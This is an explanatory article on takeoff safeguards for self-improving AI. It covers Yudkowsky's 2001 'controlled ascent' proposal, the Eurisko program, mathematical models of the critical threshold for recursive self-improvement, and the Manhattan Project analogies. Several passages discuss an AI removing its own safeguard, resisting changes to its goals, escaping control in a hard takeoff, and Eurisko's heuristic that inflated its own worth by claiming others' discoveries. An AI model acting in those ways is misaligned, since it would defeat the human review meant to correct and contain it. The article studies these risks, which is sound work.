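# Takeoff safeguards for self-improving AI when the critical threshold cannot be calculated in advance

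## The proposal and where it came from

Recursive self-improvement occurs when an AI system improves AI systems, including itself, in ways that also increase the capacity to make further improvements. Much self-improving software does not do this. A chess program that tunes how it scores positions gets better at chess but no better at tuning, so its gains soon run out. A program that also got better at tuning could use each gain to help find the next. Computer scientists have long disagreed about how far and how fast such a process could go, and about what a careful builder should do before anyone knows.

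Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do most intellectual work at or above human level. A seed AI is an AI designed to improve itself by understanding and rewriting its own code, and it may start far below AGI. A takeoff is the rise from roughly human-level AI to far above it. A "hard" takeoff takes hours to months, which is too fast for people to respond step by step. The critical threshold is the point at which one unit of improvement begins to cause more than one further unit, so that gains grow instead of fading.

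Eliezer Yudkowsky was twenty-one and had not been through high school or college when he addressed that threshold in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001). He argued that a project building a recursively self-improving system should fit it with a takeoff safeguard, a feature that slows, stops or guides the system if a takeoff begins. His simplest version counts the system's self-improvements and halts further ones when too many accumulate without human review. He called the pause a "controlled ascent". The rest of the nearly book-length document deals with the much harder problem of how to build a "Friendly AI", one that benefits people and does not harm them even after it has far surpassed its makers.

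### From atomic piles to the intelligence explosion

The comparison with nuclear physics goes back to Alan Turing's *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), which describes a neutron entering an atomic pile, the early form of nuclear reactor. If the pile is below critical size, the neutron causes a disturbance that dies away. If the pile is large enough, the disturbance grows until it destroys the pile. Turing suggested that minds might divide in the same way. He thought most human minds are subcritical, meaning that each idea they are given produces, on average, less than one idea in response. In the smallish proportion he thought were supercritical, a single idea could grow into a whole theory. He asked whether anyone could make a supercritical machine, but left the question open.

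Turing contributed the idea of a threshold between a push that fades and one that multiplies, although neither his pile nor the minds he compared it to redesign themselves. The mathematician John von Neumann included a similar threshold in his theory of automata. He held that above a certain critical size, machines that build machines could produce successors more complex than themselves, and that the process could become explosive.

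I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing during the war, extended the argument from ideas to machine design. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and those machines could design better ones still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". MIRI's *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* restates this as a claim that AI would snowball "beyond some threshold level", which is looser than Good's wording and probably more useful. Good's argument gives a level of ability that would be enough, but leaves open whether a much weaker machine that is good at improving AI specifically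 might start the process sooner.

Good also wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. He did not explain how anyone would make the machine docile.

The early writings leave open whether an explosion would happen, and the later literature is divided. Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, calls self-improving software a dream as old as computer science and analyses the computational limits on it. He also lists self-improvement as one way a sudden jump could happen, alongside a conceptual breakthrough that lets AGIs run on far less hardware and AGIs using fast computers to develop faster ones. In remarks preserved in Hibbard's (2003) mailing-list reply, *SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*, the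 AI researcher Ben Goertzel thought the main division was between people who find a hard takeoff reasonably likely, given a radical insight in AI design and a favourable run of self-improvement in one system, and people who expect true AI to arrive gradually. The economist Robin Hanson and Yudkowsky later argued over this at book length in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013); "foom" is slang for a hard takeoff.

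### Eurisko

Yudkowsky based his case for early safeguards on a real program, Eurisko. Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford, wrote it in the late 1970s and early 1980s as the successor to his earlier program, AM. Lenat had given AM about a hundred elementary concepts of set theory and some 250 heuristics, or rules of thumb, for finding interesting new concepts. By Lenat's account, AM progressed from sets to numbers and then to prime numbers, after which it made fewer discoveries. Lenat thought this happened because AM was still using the heuristics he had written for exploring sets, which worked poorly for number theory.

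Lenat's remedy was Eurisko, which he described in *EURISKO: A Program That Learns New Heuristics and Domain Concepts* (1983). He stored each heuristic in the same format as any other concept, as a record with named slots for its conditions, actions, track record and numerical worth. Heuristics operated on records, so they could now operate on each other. One heuristic might look for others that had occasionally been useful but usually wasted time, and generate narrower versions of them. The program then tried the new versions and raised or lowered their worth based on the results.

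Eurisko's best-known result came from the Traveller tournament, a war game in which players spend a fixed budget on warships. Lenat used the program to design his fleets and won in 1981 and again in 1982, though experienced players thought the fleets absurd. After about every half day of running time, he reviewed the program's output, threw out heuristics he judged bad and rewarded those he liked. He credited himself with about 60 per cent of the victory and Eurisko with 40 per cent. The self-modification also went wrong at times. One heuristic reached a very high worth only by finding valuable discoveries and adding its own name to the list of their discoverers.

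Eurisko never took off. In *Why AM and EURISKO Appear to Work* (1984), Lenat and John Seely Brown traced much of AM's success to a lucky fit between mathematics and the programming language Lisp. A small change to a short Lisp function often yields another meaningful mathematical function. Heuristics took far more code, and a small change to one usually produced nonsense. Eurisko addressed this with a richer vocabulary that made heuristics short again, but a person had to supply much of that vocabulary. In 1984 Lenat turned to Cyc, a long effort to enter common-sense knowledge into a computer by hand. In Turing's terms Eurisko looks subcritical, because its improvements led to further improvements for a while but then to fewer without new material from Lenat.

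Nearly all of this comes from Lenat, who built the program. In *Let's reimplement EURISKO* (2009), a programmer complained that Lenat's description left him mystified about what the main loop looked like, and that as far as he knew nobody had confirmed the results or seriously tried to. He asked whether Eurisko might be a case of Clever Hans, the horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its questioner's body language. The worry is fair, because Lenat pruned the heuristics twice a day.

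It does less damage to Yudkowsky's use of the story, which concerned what anyone could have known when Lenat first switched the program on. Yudkowsky acknowledged that by 2001 the idea of Eurisko turning into a superintelligence seemed absurd. But when Lenat started it, Eurisko was the first system of its kind, and no one had yet shown that human-level intelligence was out of reach on such small computers. In Yudkowsky's view, Lenat had taken a real though tiny risk, and "the sole safeguard was the impossibility of a hard takeoff". If a hard takeoff had happened anyway, nothing in Eurisko's design could have guided what came next. The Manhattan Project physicists at least worked out whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere. As far as Yudkowsky knew, nobody had even asked whether Eurisko could undergo a hard takeoff, and this disturbed him more than the size of the risk.

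### The argument of 2001

Yudkowsky spread his argument over several pages of section 5.8, between passages on the design of goal systems. It has four premises and a conclusion.

1. **A hard takeoff may become possible at a point that nobody can identify beforehand.** Eurisko is the illustration: confidence that it was harmless came afterwards. See "What the critical threshold is" and "Why the threshold cannot be calculated in advance".
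2. **That point depends on computing power and on the system's skill at rewriting itself, and has no link to the amount of safety work in the system.** A project can therefore reach it with its safety work half done or not begun. See "What the critical threshold is" and "What has been measured so far".
3. **If the safeguard is missing when the system passes that point, nobody can add it later.** Yudkowsky assumed that a hostile AI far above human level would probably mean a total loss for humanity even if its makers kept it in a basement with a text terminal and no internet connection. See "The case for installing safeguards before they are needed".
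4. **A simple safeguard is cheap.** It needs ordinary programming and no research breakthrough. See "The improvements counter, step by step".
5. **So any recursively self-improving system should have one, whether or not its makers are aiming at AGI.** See "Why the proposal covers every project".

The second premise is the least obvious. Yudkowsky wrote that the takeoff threshold is "purely a function" of the two factors. He reasoned that if researchers take a long time to work out how to build AI, computers will improve in the meantime, and the first working system will run on far more powerful hardware than it needs. Such a system could start to take off while it is still rather stupid, because raw computing power makes up for clumsy self-rewriting, and once started it would go faster and further. Luke Muehlhauser and Nick Bostrom, in *Why we need friendly AI* (2014), name "computing overhang"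 beside recursive self-improvement as a reason why control might pass suddenly from people to machines. In a mailing-list post, *SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis* (2003), Yudkowsky wrote that with enough computing power, people who do not understand what they are doing may be able to brute-force AI, but nobody can brute-force its friendliness.

"Purely" is a strong claim, though, and *Creating Friendly AI* does not derive it. A system's access to data, experiments or new chips might also matter. The argument can still hold if so, because it only needs the second premise to establish that the threshold does not depend on progress in safety work.

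The argument also requires a premise missing from the list, that the safeguard has some chance of working when a takeoff begins. Yudkowsky called the programmed version a makeshift and said that, together with a basic friendly goal system, it would give an AI a "nonzero chance" of coming through a hard takeoff safely. A system able to read its own code might remove the feature, perhaps mistaking it for a bug (see "Safeguards that the system itself must accept"). Yudkowsky's case is therefore a bet that accepts a small, certain burden for a small chance of averting a very large loss. The bet may be worth taking even for someone who thinks takeoff in a given system is very unlikely, though not for someone who puts the chance at zero.

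### The Guidelines on Friendly AI

Yudkowsky meant the proposal for other people's projects at least as much as for his own. He had founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI) with Brian and Sabine Atkins in July 2000. Its stated purpose was to create a friendly, self-improving AI, but it had no AI to safeguard. In *More on Singularity and group releases Friendly AI guidelines*, an email to the journalist Declan McCullagh, Yudkowsky (2001) protested that the institute had never hidden its lack of code, was begging for the money to start writing some, and was meanwhile doing what it could to make the outcome safer.

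One thing the institute could do was advise developers. The *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* dates the institute's "Guidelines on Friendly AI" to 14 June 2001, a day before version 1.0 of *Creating Friendly AI*, which served as their background. Yudkowsky described the Guidelines as recommendations for development, including design features that projects might soon need for "forward compatibility". He did not think any commercial system of 2001 was likely to threaten humanity, but commercial systems were getting smarter, and some early choices are hard to reverse. If every goal in a system derives from one unified set of top-level goals, programmers can later loosen that structure into independent drives. Going the other way is much harder, so he wanted projects to start with the unified design.

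He asked for different amounts of effort from different builders. A nonprofit such as his own should put in as much friendliness as the AI could usefully represent, well before the AI needed it. A company that seriously expected its project to pass the human level one day could do less: build each structural feature one step before the AI would need it, and for the rest do the tenth of the work that yields nine tenths of the benefit. The first such feature makes the AI treat its top-level goals as a fallible estimate and its programmers' statements as evidence about what those goals should be. He thought a project needs this as soon as its AI becomes able to resist having its goals changed. But he wanted the controlled ascent in every recursively self-improving system from the start, "even extremely primitive ones".

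Two years later, Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, reviewed the Guidelines' numbered design recommendations in *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI* (Hibbard, 2003). The third dealt with changes to the AI's top-level goals. The fifth required the AI to model the causal process that led to its creation, and appealed to the programmers' intentions. Hibbard objected that the recommendations relied on words such as "valid", "good" and "mistaken" without rigorous standards for any of them. He argued that wealthy organisations would build the most powerful AIs and define the words to suit themselves. He wanted government regulation, with an agency to monitor AI development and enforce the rules.

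Yudkowsky agreed that the theory was incomplete but rejected the remedy. He had never intended the Guidelines to make programmers do anything against their will, and he thought it was hopeless to enforce friendliness on an unwilling builder. He added that no guidelines he could then write would make a project safe unless its researchers understood the problem deeply enough to have written the same guidelines themselves.

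That admission undermines some of the document's advice more than the rest. A team that does not understand what makes a change of goals "valid" cannot follow a recommendation about valid changes. It can still count improvements and stop at a limit, and an inspector of the kind Hibbard wanted could check that the counter exists, provided someone has settled what counts as an improvement.

Yudkowsky later asked that any links to *Creating Friendly AI* point instead to a newer paper, which he called the standard introduction to the subject. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, he faulted his earlier self, "Eliezer2001", for failing to say "Stop" even after noticing the problem of friendliness. He thought his earlier self had wanted too much to be able to say that he was ready to start coding.

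## What the critical threshold is

Suppose an AI system makes 100 improvements to itself, and those make it good enough to find 90 more. The 90 lead to 81, the 81 to about 73, and so on. The process never quite stops, but the total approaches a limit of 1,000 improvements, including the first 100. If the first 100 lead to 110 instead, the next rounds bring 121 and then about 133, and the total grows without limit as long as each round brings 10% more improvements than the last.

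The ratio of each round to the one before it is the reproduction number, which is 0.9 in the first case and 1.1 in the second. Epidemiologists use the same term for the number of people one infected person infects. The critical threshold is a reproduction number of exactly 1. In Turing's terms, a system below this threshold is subcritical and one above it is supercritical.

Subcritical gains can still be large. If the reproduction number is R, a first batch of improvements eventually grows to 1/(1 − R) times its size, which is double when R is 0.5, ten times when it is 0.9 and a hundred times when it is 0.99. A subcritical system and a supercritical one can also look similar at first. After three rounds, the subcritical system above has made 271 improvements and the supercritical one 331. The gap takes ten rounds to become obvious, when the totals are 651 and 1,594.

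The example assumes that all improvements are the same size and that the ratio never changes. Neither is true of research, where people tend to make the easy discoveries first.

### Burtsev's model

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, defines a unit for improvement and lets the ratio change as research proceeds. He models a whole development process, meaning the AI models together with the people, computers and procedures that turn research into the next model. He calls the capability of this process x and measures it by the lowest cost of completing each task on a fixed list of research tasks to a given standard. When those costs fall, x rises by the weighted average of the logarithms of the factors by which they fall. If every cost halved, x would rise by 0.69, the natural logarithm of 2.

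Four quantities then decide what happens to a gain in x:

- a, the recursive gain, is how strongly better AI raises the productivity of the research that makes the next AI, if nothing gets in the way. With a = 3, a rise of 0.01 in x makes later research about 3 per cent more productive.
- χ (chi), the operational closure, is the share of that gain that survives the development pipeline, from 0 to 1. An AI system may propose a better training method, but the gain is lost if the method fails its tests, if no computers are free to try it, or if nobody builds it into the next model.
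- σ (sigma), the frontier hardening, is the rate at which further progress gets more difficult as x rises. With σ = 2, a rise of 0.01 in x makes research about 2 per cent less productive, because the problems left over are harder.
- τ (tau) is the delay between an improvement and its return as more productive research.

The reproduction number is the feedback divided by the hardening:

R = χa / σ

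R is aχ/σ, which the paper's conclusion misprints as χ/aσ. If a = 3, χ = 0.5 and σ = 2, then after a rise of 0.01 in x, better AI makes later research 1.5 per cent more productive and harder problems make it 2 per cent less productive. R is 1.5/2 = 0.75, so the system is subcritical.

The formula comes from a stability test. In the model, the speed of progress is the product of a baseline r for research effort, a difficulty factor that shrinks as x rises, and a feedback factor that grows with the level x had reached a time τ ago. Burtsev nudges x slightly above the path it would have followed. Hardening shrinks the nudge at a rate proportional to σ, while feedback enlarges it, after the delay, at a rate proportional to χa. The nudge grows if R is above 1, but if R is below 1 it fades and the system returns to its old path.

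Research effort, r, does not affect R. A laboratory that doubles r by hiring or by buying more computers doubles both the wear and the replenishment, so it progresses faster with the same R. The speed of progress is therefore only weak evidence of whether a system is supercritical.

The delay doesn't affect whether a nudge grows, but it limits how fast. However much effort goes in, the growth rate cannot exceed (ln R)/τ, the rate that multiplies the nudge by R once per delay. With a delay of half a year and R = 1.1, the nudge needs at least 3.6 years to double. With R = 2, it could double every six months.

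### A worked case

Burtsev's reference case puts today's capability at x = 0 and the limit of the current research paradigm at x = 1. Hardening is β/(1 − x) with β = 2, so it starts at 2, reaches 4 halfway and climbs without limit near the end. Closure follows an S-shaped curve, χ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−kx)) with k = 10, which gives 0.5 at the start and about 0.95 by x = 0.3. Putting these together:

R(x) = aχ(x)(1 − x)/2

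At the start, this equals a/4. After that, the pipeline passes on more of each gain, but the remaining problems get harder, so R can rise for a while and then fall.

With a = 3, R starts at 0.75, rises above 1 near x = 0.11, peaks at about 1.06 around x = 0.2 and falls below 1 again near x = 0.30. Burtsev places AGI at x = 0.5 and artificial superintelligence (ASI), AI far above the human level, at x = 0.8. The supercritical stretch therefore ends well before AGI, where R is back to about 0.75.

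That stretch would be very hard to notice from outside. Feedback and hardening nearly cancel each other out, so x climbs at an almost steady 0.04 a year until AGI. By Burtsev's formula, a nudge given when R is highest would take more than a century to double. Yet the system reaches AGI in 12.9 years, compared with 24 years in the same model without feedback.

The table gives his times for four values of a. The values of R follow from the formula above.

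| Scenario | a | R at start | Peak R | Years to AGI | Years to ASI | Years from AGI to ASI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 0 | 0 | 0 | 24.00 | 96.00 | 72.00 |
| Smooth scaling | 0.5 | 0.13 | 0.18 | 21.35 | 74.13 | 52.79 |
| Weak supercriticality | 3 | 0.75 | 1.06 | 12.90 | 24.73 | 11.83 |
| Transient takeoff | 6 | 1.50 | 2.11 | 8.40 | 11.08 | 2.69 |
| Rapid AGI-to-ASI | 15 | 3.75 | 5.29 | 4.50 | 4.95 | 0.45 |

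These are scenarios, not forecasts. Burtsev chose the baseline so that AGI would arrive in 2050 without feedback, a date loosely based on expert surveys. He says that no direct measurement constrains a, β or k. Even the figure of 0.5 for closure today comes from where he placed the S-curve, not from observations in any laboratory.

The table isolates the effect of a, since nothing else varies between the rows. At a = 0.5 the system never comes near the threshold, but feedback still brings AGI forward by 2.7 years and ASI by 22. Raising a from 3 to 15 moves AGI by a little over eight years and cuts the gap between AGI and ASI from nearly twelve years to under six months. In the last row, R stays above 1 until x is about 0.87, so the system reaches both AGI and ASI within one supercritical stretch. In this model, the date of AGI is therefore a poor guide to how long people would have before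 ASI.

### Other statements of the condition

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) asked how much an AI system gains when it uses its improved thinking to improve its thinking further. He called this return on cognitive reinvestment k, a letter borrowed from reactor physics, and sorted the debate into three positions.

If k is below 1, the result is a "fizzle". The argument for this outcome is that most search problems require exponentially more computing for each equal gain in performance. An AI system that invests an amount of work w gets back log(w), and adding that return to its next investment barely helps. Starting from w = 1,000, the successive returns are 6.908, 6.915 and 6.915. If k is slightly above 1, the result is "combustion", in which progress speeds up gradually, like the growth of the world economy, and no single AI system does more than a small fraction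 of the work. Yudkowsky attributed roughly this view to Robin Hanson, though Hanson had not confirmed that the summary was fair. An "explosion" requires k well above 1. Yudkowsky based his case for an explosion on human evolution, which did not need exponentially more selection for each gain in thinking ability, and on the fact that people have never been able to use the gains from their inventions to get faster or larger brains.

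He offered no way to compute k, and posed the formal treatment as an open problem. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson took up a narrower version of the question in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They assume that AI already does all the research on AI software, and that the stock of computers is fixed. Their toy model starts with one AI researcher that writes one paper a month. Two papers double its efficiency, so the same computers can run two researchers. If the next doubling takes 6 papers and the one after that 18, the doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress keeps slowing. If the second doubling takes only 3 papers, and each later one takes 1.5 times as many as the last, the doublings take 2 months, 1.5 months and so on, and the infinite series of doublings adds up to 8 months.

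Forethought defines r as the number of times software doubles for each doubling of the cumulative research spent on it. The critical threshold is r = 1, where each doubling of software needs exactly twice as much research as the one before. An explosion needs r above 1. If the first doubling takes a month, then at r = 0.7 each doubling takes 35 per cent longer than the last, while at r = 3 each takes 63 per cent as long as the last. Although progress slows at r = 0.7, software would still become about thirty times better in a bit under a year.

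*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) drops the assumption that AI does all the work. It uses elasticities, which measure the percentage change in one quantity that follows from a 1 per cent change in another. Its central variable is algorithmic efficiency, which rises when developers can reach the same capability with less training computation.

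To illustrate the condition with invented numbers, suppose a 1 per cent rise in efficiency speeds up further discoveries by 0.3 per cent directly, because old ideas help with new ones. Suppose it also makes AI models 0.5 per cent more capable, and every 1 per cent of extra capability speeds up discovery by 1.2 per cent. The effect through better AI is then 0.5 × 1.2 = 0.6, and the total elasticity is 0.3 + 0.6 = 0.9. Because this is below 1, the percentage growth rate of efficiency falls as efficiency rises. At exactly 1, the growth rate stays constant, which is exponential growth. Above 1, the growth rate rises even without more staff or computers, which the economists call a self-sustaining acceleration.

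The sum can also be written as a fraction. Old ideas contribute 0.3, so better AI has to supply the other 0.7 to reach 1. It supplies 0.6, and 0.6/0.7 is 0.86. This fraction is Burtsev's R in other notation, with feedback through better AI in the numerator and the growing difficulty of research in the denominator. It passes 1 exactly when the sum does. Forethought's r is the special case in which doubling software quality doubles research effort. Burtsev notes that Cunningham and colleagues reached their closely related condition independently. The agreement is encouraging, but all three start from much the same picture of research, in which researchers get better while problems get harder, and they could all be wrong about it in the same way.

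The condition can also be expressed as an exponent. In *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity*, Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari (2025) consider a capability that grows at a rate proportional to its own level raised to a power p. Capability reaches infinity at a finite date if p is above 1, but never does if p is 1 or less and the multiplier stays bounded. For a capability that starts at 1 with a multiplier of 0.1 a year, their formula gives a date within 10 years when p = 2 and within 100 years when p = 1.1. They treat this result as conditional and add that limits on energy, memory and communication can rule out the infinite case.

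All of these conditions depend on how one measures improvement. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) gives the example of computer chess. Chess programs have improved roughly linearly in Elo ratings, the usual score for players, but Elo is a logarithmic scale, so the same progress looks exponential when measured by the odds of winning. Burtsev's x is logarithmic too, so steady progress in x means exponential progress in cost. A reproduction number of 1 on one scale need not be 1 on another, so a claim that a system has "passed 1" is incomplete without the scale. Jafari and colleagues maintain that their exponent survives any such rescaling of the underlying scores, but this cannot be right in general, because adding a constant to a capability score changes the exponent.

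### Why passing 1 does not mean growth without limit

R describes a system at one moment. In Burtsev's reference case, R eventually falls below 1 because hardening increases without limit as x nears the end of the paradigm, while the feedback stays bounded. A breakthrough can then raise R above 1 again. For example, with a = 3 and x = 0.5, R is about 0.75. If a new kind of AI architecture moved the end of the paradigm from 1 to 1.5, hardening would drop from 4 to 2, and R would rise to about 1.5. Burtsev expects that a real history could contain several supercritical episodes, each ending as researchers exhaust the possibilities opened by the latest breakthrough.

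Cunningham and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by considering that AI helps with some tasks more than others. Suppose training a model involves two steps that initially need equal amounts of computing, and AI can improve only one of them. Eliminating the computing for that step would only halve the total. Progress may accelerate sharply for a time and then stall because the other step has not improved, a pattern the economists call a "growth spurt". Progress also stalls when there is little room left for improvement. Software that already uses half of a chip's capacity, for example, can only double its use. Shortages of human judgement, computing for experiments or data could also weaken the loop as it speeds up. An acceleration might also stay narrow, with AI getting rapidly better at optimising algorithms but not much better at the rest of economic work.

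Even if none of this happened and the feedback stayed above the threshold indefinitely, the toy model's infinite progress in 8 months would still not follow. Ord shows that this result depends on treating improvement as continuous, when in practice each AI system has to design, train and test its successor before the next round can begin. He calls the length of a round the generation time. If a round always takes at least a month, say, only about eight rounds fit into eight months, and a finite number of finite gains adds up to a finite total, however large the gains are.

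Ord proves that capability can become infinite by a finite date only if the generation times add up to a finite total while the gains add up without limit. In a 1985 example from the early AI researcher Ray Solomonoff, AIs do the research and run on ever faster computers. The first doubling of computer speed takes two years, the next takes one, the next half a year, and so on, so infinitely many doublings are complete after four years. Generation times that shrink in proportion to 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on would not be enough, because that series adds up to infinity. Ord thinks generation times are very unlikely to approach zero. Developers can revise the software around a model in seconds, but a better training method takes months and a new generation of chip-making machines can take decades. He expects the fast loops to stop producing gains if the slow ones make no progress.

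Many kinds of growth eventually outrun every exponential yet remain finite on every date. Ord gives the example of a measure that grows by 10 per cent one month, 20 per cent the next, 30 per cent the month after, and so on. In the course he considers plausible, progress speeds up while AI shortens each round of improvement, settles into a much faster exponential once the rounds can get no shorter, and finally levels off at some ceiling. He doesn't find this reassuring, because even if AI only made research ten times faster, with no explosion, each year would bring a decade's worth of progress at the human pace.

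### Why the threshold is not a level of intelligence

Capability affects R only through feedback and hardening, so takeoff doesn't necessarily start when AI becomes smart enough, as people often suggest. In Burtsev's four scenarios, the AI is equally capable when it reaches the AGI mark, but R at that point is 0.12, 0.75, 1.5 or 3.7, depending on a. In the a = 3 scenario, R is about 0.75 both today and at AGI, with a supercritical period in between.

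The critical threshold therefore seems to lie below Good's ultraintelligent machine, a condition Yudkowsky called sufficient but "far more than necessary". Natural selection produced human intelligence without foresight or understanding, through an enormous amount of trial and error. An AI system much less clever than a human computer scientist, but much more efficient than evolution, might start a similar process, since it could immediately use each improvement in its search for the next. Yudkowsky suggested an upper bound of a machine equal to John von Neumann at computer science, running faster than a person and in many copies. He thought that if this could not start an intelligence explosion, probably nothing could. An optimising compiler (a program that makes other programs run faster) provides a lower bound, since running it on itself repeatedly does not cause a takeoff. His median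 guess lay somewhere between the two and was based mostly on ignorance.

Yudkowsky also described a world in which intelligence would matter a great deal. He pointed out that mice would do no better than chance at redesigning mice. If AI is similar, it contributes almost nothing to its own improvement until it can do competent computer science, and people have to do the work of getting it there. Recursive gain would then stay near zero until around the human level, where it would climb steeply, so the threshold might in practice be close to a particular ability. But that would depend on how recursive gain varies with capability, which somebody would have to find out.

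Full automation of research does not show that the critical threshold has been crossed either. An AI workforce could replace every researcher in a laboratory, and progress could still slow down if problems got harder faster than the workforce improved. Cunningham and colleagues make this point against Good, who thought an explosion would "unquestionably" follow. Conversely, Burtsev's closure can be high while many people are still at work, provided they test and adopt the AI's contributions efficiently.

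Yudkowsky named two factors in 2001: the system's skill at rewriting itself and computing power. The first corresponds fairly well to recursive gain, and the second less closely. In Burtsev's basic model, more computing power speeds up progress without changing R, though he allows that it could also strengthen feedback or let more of the gain through. Progress in the theory of safe AI is absent from all of these formulas, as Yudkowsky's argument requires.

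Human review affects R through closure, χ. If people inspect the changes that an AI system proposes and reject some of the useful ones, χ and R both fall. If they approve every change but take longer to do so, only the delay τ grows, and a supercritical system stays supercritical but improves more slowly. A controlled ascent would hold χ at zero throughout, however large *a* became.

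## Why the threshold cannot be calculated in advance

Physicists twice faced a threshold of this kind in the 1940s, and both times they calculated beforehand where they were relative to it. People who argue about AI takeoff often cite these cases, which also show what such a calculation requires.

### Chicago Pile-1

In 1942, at the University of Chicago, Enrico Fermi's team built the first nuclear reactor, a stack of graphite blocks, many of them holding uranium. When a uranium nucleus splits, it releases neutrons, and some of these split other nuclei. The multiplication factor, k, is the average number of further splittings that one splitting causes. It is a reproduction number, and the critical threshold is again 1.

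Fermi's team could measure how close their pile was to the threshold. Uranium gives off a few neutrons on its own, and a subcritical pile multiplies them by 1/(1 − k), the same formula that gives the total of a shrinking series of improvements. The team stacked the blocks in layers and counted neutrons as they went. They plotted a quantity that falls as the count rises and reaches zero when k reaches 1, then extended a line through the points to estimate how many layers remained. On the night of 1 December, with the 57th layer in place, the count showed that the pile would go critical once someone pulled out the neutron-absorbing cadmium control rods.

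The next day, Fermi had the last rod drawn out in steps. Before one 12-inch pull, he announced that this time the reading would keep climbing. According to *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*, an essay that accompanies Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, k reached 1.0006 and the radioactivity doubled every two minutes. Fermi let the pile run for 28 minutes, or 14 doublings, which increased the radioactivity about 16,000-fold, and then shut it down.

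The doubling took as long as two minutes only because of delayed neutrons. More than 99 per cent of the neutrons leave almost at the instant a nucleus splits, and the other 0.65 per cent or so come from the fragments seconds or even a minute later. At k = 1.0006, the instant neutrons alone give a factor of about 0.994, so the reaction could not grow without the delayed neutrons, which slowed it down. Above about k = 1.0065, the instant neutrons alone would have been enough for growth, and the reaction could have run away too fast for anyone to push a rod back in. Fermi's team knew about both kinds of neutron and stopped well short of that second threshold.

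An AI project might also have a second threshold, because some of its improvements take effect much sooner than others. As long as the slow improvements are needed to keep R above 1, they limit how fast the project improves. If the fast ones ever become enough on their own, progress could speed up abruptly.

Good physics did not always prevent dangerous errors. In 1954, the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb exploded with about three times the expected force, because its designers had assumed that one of the two forms of lithium in the fuel would not react. *If Anyone Builds It* concedes that a similar surprise in Fermi's pile could have left a "Chicago Exclusion Zone".

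### Igniting the atmosphere

Also in 1942, the physicist Edward Teller raised the possibility that a fission bomb might heat the air enough for nitrogen nuclei to fuse. The fusion might then heat more air and spread through the whole atmosphere. Hans Bethe, who led the theorists at Los Alamos, put the probability very low. But *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024) points out that nobody had yet measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse. Teller, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin set out the calculation in a secret report in 1946, a year after the Trinity test, the first atomic bomb explosion.

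The three physicists compared the rate at which fusion adds energy to hot air with the rate at which electrons in the air lose energy as X-rays, which escape because air is transparent to them. The burning can sustain itself only if fusion supplies energy faster than the X-rays carry it off. They called the ratio of loss to production the "safety factor", so ignition would require a safety factor below 1.

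Where data were lacking, "Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs" assumed the worst. It assumed, for example, that two nitrogen nuclei react whenever they come close enough to touch, and that every reaction releases the largest plausible amount of energy. Even so, the air lost more energy than fusion released at every temperature. The margin was thinnest just above 10 MeV, or more than a hundred billion degrees, where fusion replaced about 63 per cent of the energy lost, giving a safety factor of about 1.6. The paper estimated that heating enough air to that temperature would take more than a thousand tonnes of fissile material, even if every atom split and no energy was wasted, compared with the roughly six kilograms of plutonium in the Trinity bomb.

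They concluded that it was "unreasonable to expect" the reaction to spread, but allowed that a more complex kind of burning might still sustain itself. They called for more work because the argument was complicated and had too little experimental support. In the early 1950s, Oak Ridge National Laboratory built an accelerator to run the experiments, which showed that nitrogen nuclei fuse less readily than the report had assumed. Bethe (2020), an article that the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* put online after his death, reaches the same conclusion by a different argument. He compared the bomb's surroundings with the inside of stars, where such reactions should be more frequent and yet take millions of years to use up their fuel.

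Yudkowsky wrote in 2001 that the probability of ignition before Trinity was "allegedly set at three in one million". That figure is best read as one man's limit, recalled 14 years after the test. It goes back to a 1959 interview that the novelist Pearl Buck conducted with Arthur Compton, who had run the Chicago laboratory. In Buck's wording, which appears in Discover's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, three in a million was the highest risk at which Compton would have gone ahead, and the calculated figure came out slightly lower. Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* has "one in three million", a ninth of the risk. The 1946 report gives no probability, only a ratio of energies. The physicists who wrote it asked for further experiments, so it does not support Yudkowsky's claim that calculations after the test definitively proved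 ignition impossible.

### From uranium to AI

The physicists knew which equations applied. They could measure the quantities in them or, where a measurement was missing, use a value that was surely too pessimistic. The properties of uranium and nitrogen also stay the same from one measurement to the next.

Nobody can do the equivalent calculation for AI. Equations such as Burtsev's are untested proposals about how research works, whereas physicists had tested theirs. *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, from If Anyone Builds It, uses human evolution to illustrate the problem. A human brain is three or four times the size of a chimpanzee's and otherwise much like it, yet only humans have been to the moon. Language may have made the difference, or abstract thought, or several abilities that each had to become good enough. Since nobody knows what mattered, nobody can check how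 close an AI system is to having it.

Yudkowsky (2008), in a chapter on AI as a factor in global risk, used Fermi's nuclear pile mainly to illustrate how abruptly a process can change at a threshold. Fermi's workers added material slowly and steadily, and the bricks were the same on both sides of the threshold. Yudkowsky argued that there is likewise a huge difference between a self-improvement that triggers 0.9994 further improvements on average and one that triggers 1.0006. He also warned against judging the speed of a takeoff by the speed of AI research, since physicists had spent years working towards a reaction whose steps take a tiny fraction of a second.

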